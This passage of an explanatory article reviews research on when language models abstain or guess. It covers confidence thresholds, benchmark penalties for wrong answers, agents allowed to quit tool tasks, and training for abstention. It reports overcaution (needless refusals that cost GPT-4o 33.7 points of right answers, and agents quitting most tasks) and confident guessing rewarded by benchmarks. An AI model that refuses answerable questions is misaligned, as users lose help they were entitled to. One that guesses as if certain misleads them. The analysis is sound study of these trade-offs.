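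GPT-4o was also too cautious. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was only 46%. The fitted curve implies that it would abstain on about 18% of these questions even at a threshold of zero, and answer about 15% at a threshold of 100%. Raising the threshold by 10 points made its answers only about one percentage point more accurate.

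Part of this mismatch may arise because the researchers compared each threshold with a corrected probability that was not available to the model. DeepSeek's original probabilities were so overconfident that correcting them required a temperature of 29.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. An operator who gives a model a threshold therefore has to test how the model responds to it, much as the operator of the ticket router had to test thresholds on held-out requests.

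The models in the study were no longer the newest when it appeared, and they had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing. Every question had an answer, so the study doesn't show how the models handle questions that have none. Kumaran and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and others, subtitled "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions". A model's confidence in its answer may be a poor guide to whether the question can be answered. For example, a model given only a train's speed and departure time could assume a distance, calculate when the train will arrive, and be very confident in its arithmetic.

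### Needless refusals

A needless refusal is an abstention on a question that the model would have answered correctly. Comparing the first two phases gives a rough count. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer and 30.0% when it could abstain, so the option to abstain lost it 33.7 points of right answers. It also avoided 22.9 points of wrong ones. (These are net figures, because the models sometimes changed their answers between phases.)

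| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Harm of an error at which abstention breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.5 points | 13.7 points | 1.0 |
| Qwen 80B | 25.7 points | 18.1 points | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.7 points | 22.9 points | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 53.9 points | 28.1 points | 1.9 |

In the last column, a right answer is worth 1 and an abstention 0. DeepSeek's caution was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer did good. That is plausible for medical advice but less so for trivia questions.

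The abstentions were also poorly targeted. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have lost GPT-4o 36.1 points of right answers and avoided 20.5 points of wrong ones, which is only slightly worse than its actual result. DeepSeek's abstentions were no better targeted. GPT-4o's error rate fell steadily as its corrected confidence rose, so an external threshold on that confidence would probably have selected questions for abstention better than GPT-4o did.

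The prompt's false warning that some questions had no correct answer may be partly to blame, because a careful model would be right to abstain more often if the warning were true.

### Why guessing pays

Models also guess when they should abstain, and most tests encourage this by scoring only accuracy. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right only about once in 365 times, but on these tests it still scores better on average than "I don't know".

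Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, and the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. The model that guesses scores 70 and the one that abstains scores 60, even though the first gave 30 wrong answers and the second gave none.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of x, a model that answers and is right with probability p scores on average

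p × 1 − (1 − p) × x

This is positive when p is above x ÷ (1 + x). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, an examiner sets x ÷ (1 + x) equal to t, which gives

x = t ÷ (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.) The examiner uses the forager's formula for the threshold, L ÷ (L + G), but sets the threshold first and works out the loss from it. With a penalty of 3, the guesser in the example scores 70 − 90 = −20 and the honest model still scores 60.

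The paper examines ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its marking guide, an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains an invention. A separate test for invented answers can't do much to discourage guessing if most other tests reward it, so the paper recommends adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks.

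It also recommends stating the threshold in each question. Otherwise the model isn't told how cautious to be, and no imperfect model can be best for every penalty. However, the fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' study suggests that this won't be enough, because models follow such instructions unevenly.

Test scores explain why a model guesses, but not why it lacks the answer. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the paper proves a minimum error rate for base models, which are trained only to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model will get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. According to the paper, these errors are not inevitable, because a model can avoid them by abstaining.

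### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduces a benchmark of factual questions that penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then scales the total so that a perfect score is 100. This penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, above which answering scores better on average than abstaining.

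A model's index is therefore its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so we can work out both wrong answers and abstentions from the published scores. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, so it must have got about 24% wrong and abstained on the other 9%. The table repeats this calculation for two models from earlier in the year. The GPT-5.5 scores come from one Artificial Analysis listing, and the Gemini scores combine that listing with another from the same site. The last column applies the stricter penalty of 3 to the same answers.

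| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | −11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini, but it gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 86% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about 49% for Gemini. Which of the two is better depends on the penalty for errors. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, all three models would score below zero. An operator who needed that level of confidence would do better with a model that never answered, unless the models abstained more often in response to the penalty.

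Scores have risen quickly. Soon after the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the listing that includes Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra has the best score, 44. Fable 5.1 still answers more than nine questions in ten, which suggests that such gains come at least partly from knowing more.

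The same listing shows why a low rate of wrong answers isn't enough. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. The lowest rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that abstains on nearly every question it doesn't answer correctly.

### Agents that may quit

Errors can do more harm when a model uses tools to send money or unlock doors. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents become safer when they are allowed to quit a task. They used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates the tools and their results, so mistakes do no real damage. The user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. In one example, the user wants to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the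 agent could let in the wrong person.

The researchers tried three prompts on 12 models, counting one twice because they ran it with and without extended reasoning. The standard prompt didn't mention quitting. The second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third instructed it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. A separate language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

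Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and instructions on when to quit raised it by 0.39. Average helpfulness hardly changed. The table shows some results for the standard prompt and the prompt with instructions.

| Model | Safety: standard | Safety: instructions | Helpfulness: standard | Helpfulness: instructions | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 72% |
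| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | 1.98 | 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1% |

Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average across all models, but by 0.10 across the six proprietary ones. GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its helpfulness. The open models gained slightly, though most of them hardly ever quit.

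Surprisingly, Claude 4 Sonnet could quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks and remain almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues think agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway, which fits the low helpfulness scores under the standard prompt. But the result also depends on how Qwen3-32B scored an agent that stopped and explained what it needed to know. Qwen3-32B was also one of the models tested, and its scores may differ from a person's.

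The scenarios also can't measure needless refusals properly, because every one contains a hidden risk. An agent that quit every task would look very safe here. Finding out how often the instructions cause needless refusals in ordinary use would require giving the same agents clear, harmless tasks and counting how many they abandoned. GPT-5's results suggest that a better agent may need to quit less. With the standard prompt, it was nearly as safe as GPT-4o with instructions to quit, and more than twice as helpful.

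### Abandoning a line of reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which can take thousands of tokens. A model can abstain before it starts, when it may be too early to tell whether it will succeed, or at the end, when it has already used the computation. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead let the model stop at any token.

They give a correct final answer a value of 1, a wrong one 0, and abstention a value r between them, which reflects how useful the fallback is. If the model has a probability V of eventually reaching the right answer, carrying on is worth V. The model should therefore stop when

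V < r

Say that passing the problem to a stronger model is worth 0.3. If the chance of success starts at 60%, falls to 45% after a doubtful step and then to 20% after a clear mistake, the model stops at the mistake. Raising r makes it stop more often. (The paper remarks that a lower r gives more accurate answers, but its own rule implies the opposite.)

With an accurate V, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing, and it does better if V can fall below r. But it can still stop too early. Suppose V is 25%, and the next hundred tokens will show whether the approach works. If it does, the answer is certain to be right. The rule stops immediately and gets 0.3. A model that waited would get 1 a quarter of the time and could still abstain the rest of the time, for an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475. As with the forager's second look, it can be worth getting more information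 before giving up. This calculation doesn't count the computation used by the extra tokens.

Nobody can observe V, so the researchers trained a small network to estimate it from the model's activations at each token. They tested the rule on two small models, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, with school and olympiad mathematics problems. Phi-3 solved only 16% of the olympiad problems. When it abandoned 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. At this level of abstention, the method also saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as deciding before the start.

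Abandoning 90% of olympiad problems would lose Qwen2.5 many more right answers than Phi-3. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would give about 6 right answers instead of 16, and 4 wrong ones instead of 84. Qwen2.5 would give 9 right answers instead of 43, and 1 wrong one instead of 57. Abstaining this often makes much more sense for Phi-3, because it would have failed on about 80 of the 90 abandoned problems, compared with 56 for Qwen2.5.

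### Training a model to abstain

A designer can either train a model to abstain on its own or let it answer every question and apply an external threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and three sets of factual questions.

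Zhang and colleagues' main example of abstention training is TruthRL, which rewards a model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Models trained this way made fewer errors than untrained models with an external threshold, even when both answered the same share of questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the trained models may be better at choosing when to abstain, or may just be better at answering the questions.

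Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong and has to abstain on 30. If it would have got 24 of those 30 wrong, it makes 16 errors in its 70 answers, a selective risk of 23%. If training also corrects four of those errors, the selective risk falls to 12 in 70, or 17%, although the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

When the researchers separated these effects, the advantage in abstaining depended on which confidence figure they used for the external threshold. The table shows the percentage of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong.

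| Method | Abstentions on wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Threshold on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 59.5% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times. The external threshold on semantic entropy was as good as TruthRL at deciding when to abstain, and about 16% of abstentions were needless with either method. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its selective risk by about 5 percentage points.

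The researchers then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold afterwards. They measured confidence with a small predictor fitted to the trained model's activations. On average, this method had a selective risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL at the same coverage, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. But the gain came from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL did better by 0.3 points on average.

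A stronger argument for the external threshold is that an operator can move it at any time to change coverage, the share of questions answered, while a trained model answers at a fixed rate. Across three versions of TruthRL trained with different rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Adding a threshold to such a model can only make it answer less, because the threshold can't recover answers the model has declined to give.

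However, these thresholds require an answer first. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) studied models that must decide before answering whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They used reinforcement learning to reward the models for judging correctly whether they could solve a problem. They scored these judgements by macro-F1, which weights the two choices equally and is 1 when every judgement is correct.

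On mathematics problems, the training raised the scores of two small Qwen models from about 0.5 to about 0.85, and they solved problems as well as before. A separate predictor that left the model unchanged scored about 0.7. For one of the models, the researchers also tested methods that first generate one or more answers. The best of these scored 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the trained model in the same test. It needed five full answers to each problem, while the trained model used about 151 tokens to decide.

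The training method matters a great deal. When the researchers instead trained the same two models to copy the correct decision without any reasoning, the models lost almost 90% of their ability to solve mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning helped less with science questions. Its scores on them ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across six models, and on the largest model it did slightly worse than simpler training that included written reasoning.

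The definition of a solvable mathematics problem was also generous, since the model had to get it right at least once in five attempts. A model could therefore be scored as correct for keeping a problem that it would get wrong four times out of five. An operator who allows only one attempt would need a stricter standard.
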